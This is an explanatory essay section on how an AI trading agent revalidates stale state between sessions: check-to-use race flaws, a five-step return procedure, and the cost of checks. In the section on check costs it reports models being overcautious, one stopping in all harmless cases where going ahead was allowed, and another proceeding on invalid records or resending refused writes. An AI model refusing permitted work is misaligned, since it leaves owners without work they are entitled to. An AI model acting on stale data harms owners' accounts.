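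### Changes between the check and the action

Information the agent has just read can become outdated within the same session. Suppose instead that the agent cancelled its buy order at midnight and left only the stop order open. By noon the price is $46.20, still above the stop price of $46, so the stop order has not executed. The agent reads a holding of 1,000 units and sends an order to sell them. Before that order arrives, the price touches $46 and the stop order sells the same 1,000 units. If the exchange allows borrowing, the agent's order also executes and the account owes 1,000 units, although the agent's information was correct a second earlier.

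Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in 66 everyday agent tasks, such as reading a calendar and then booking a meeting, and judged 56 of them vulnerable. They tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request made little difference, and an automatic detector caught only 14% of the risky sequences in the agent's own plans. The third combined the check and the action in a single tool, so that no model reasoning took place between them. Together, the defences lowered the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8% and cut the time between check and action from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

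A shorter interval makes a collision less likely but doesn't rule it out. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that later work found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents. Only the exchange can compare the trading agent's order with the holding at the moment of execution, so the best protection is an order that the exchange will reject if it exceeds the holding. If the exchange offers no such order but lets customers amend an existing one, the agent could change the stop order into an immediate sale. That would leave only one order for the 1,000 units, and it could execute only once.

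### A return procedure

The experiments suggest five steps for the start of a session. An ordinary program can do the first three before the model runs.

1. *Establish the time elapsed.* The program subtracts the end of the last session from the current time, counts any sessions the scheduler skipped or merged, and states which dates in the notes have passed.
2. *Read the live state.* It gets the holding, open orders and recent trades from the exchange, current permissions from the issuing service, and new messages from the owner.
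3. *Compare this with the recorded assumptions.* It lists every difference and gives the list to the model along with the notes.
4. *Revalidate each commitment.* The model or a fixed rule decides whether to keep, change or close each one, given the current facts, permission and goal.
5. *Act through checks at the commit point.* Each order carries its session number, the approval it relies on and a limit tied to the current holding.

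In the opening example, the program would produce something like this:

| Item | Notes from midnight | State at noon | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | 1,000 units | 500 units | The plan to sell 1,000 no longer works |
| Stop order | Open at $46 for 1,000 units | Executed | The remaining 500 units have no protection |
| Buy order | Open at $48 for 500 units | Executed | There is nothing left to cancel |
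| Permission | May sell the whole holding | May sell up to 200 units | A full sale needs a new approval |
| Goal | Raise money for a car | No message since midnight | Ask the owner before selling for this reason |

The third step works only if the previous session recorded its assumptions in a form that a program can check. For example, a program can compare "1,000 units held, according to the exchange at 00:09; the stop order depends on this" with a new reading, but it can't do this with "The position is safe." Recent trades matter as well as current totals. If the stop order had sold 1,000 units and another order had bought 1,000, the holding would match the notes, but the new units would have no stop order.

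Goals need their own expiry dates because silence from the owner is ambiguous. The owner could record that the sale is to pay for a car and that this reason holds until Friday. After Friday, the agent would keep its protective orders but make no further sales for that purpose until the owner confirmed it.

If a write is refused at the fifth step, the agent should return to the second step and read the current state again. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, Qwen tended to resend a refused write, while the other four models usually read the current state first. Software can enforce this reread by rejecting a second attempt until the agent has done it. Rereading also shows whether the first attempt took effect after all, which matters because some frameworks repeat completed steps when a run resumes.

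Each step answers a failure that someone has observed, but nobody has tested the five together on an agent that returns to real commitments.

### What the checks cost

In Santos-Grueiro's measurements, the check at the commit point added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took around 50 milliseconds. Connecting it to LangChain took 187 lines of code. Working out which facts each approval depends on is likely to take the owner much longer.

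Unnecessary refusals may be the bigger problem. One policy tied each approval to the whole record, so a change to a field the agent had never used blocked legitimate writes. Models can also be too cautious. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro gave models a record and a note on whether it was still valid, and asked them to go ahead or stop. GPT-5.6 went ahead in only four of 215 cases with an invalid record, but it also stopped in all 54 harmless cases pending another check, which the test did not allow. Qwen went ahead in 207 of the 215 invalid cases. An owner who leaves this judgement to the model may therefore get an agent that almost always stops or one that almost always goes ahead, depending on the model.

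Prices also change while a model is reasoning. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, tested agents in a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running during the model's reasoning. In one task, the agent messages several colleagues and has to order a cab if nobody answers within three minutes. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42%, but completed none of the tasks with deadlines. It completed 34% of them when the reasoning time was removed, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8% to 27%. Both models are from 2025, and faster ones may do better. Both still failed most of these tasks without the delay, so speed explains only part of the result.

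The cost of the trading agent's checks when it returns depends on how fast the price is falling. If the price is falling by $0.25 an hour, spending the whole ten-minute session on checks costs about $21 on 500 units, far less than the $2,500 or more that the mistaken sale could cost. If the price is falling by $1 a minute, the same ten minutes cost $5,000.

### When to act first

An action is a good candidate to take immediately if it would be right whatever the agent finds in its remaining checks. One example is placing a stop order on the 500 unprotected units. The owner would want it whether or not they still plan to buy a car, and the agent can cancel it a few minutes later. Selling all 500 at once should wait, because it makes sense only if the goal still stands and the permission covers the sale.

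Even an urgent action requires knowing the current holding, which usually takes a fraction of a second to read. An agent that skips this check could again try to sell 1,000 units that the account doesn't have. The program that starts the session can therefore read the holding and place any missing stop order at a distance the owner has chosen before starting the model. These steps don't use a language model, so they take about as long in a market crash as on a quiet day.

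If the price has already fallen below the chosen level, a new stop order would sell immediately. The owner has to decide in advance whether the program should place the order anyway, sell part of the holding or wait for the model. The baseline right to sell has to cover that choice, because there may be no time to request a new permission. The program should also log what it did and why, so that the model doesn't mistake the new order for one of its own from midnight.
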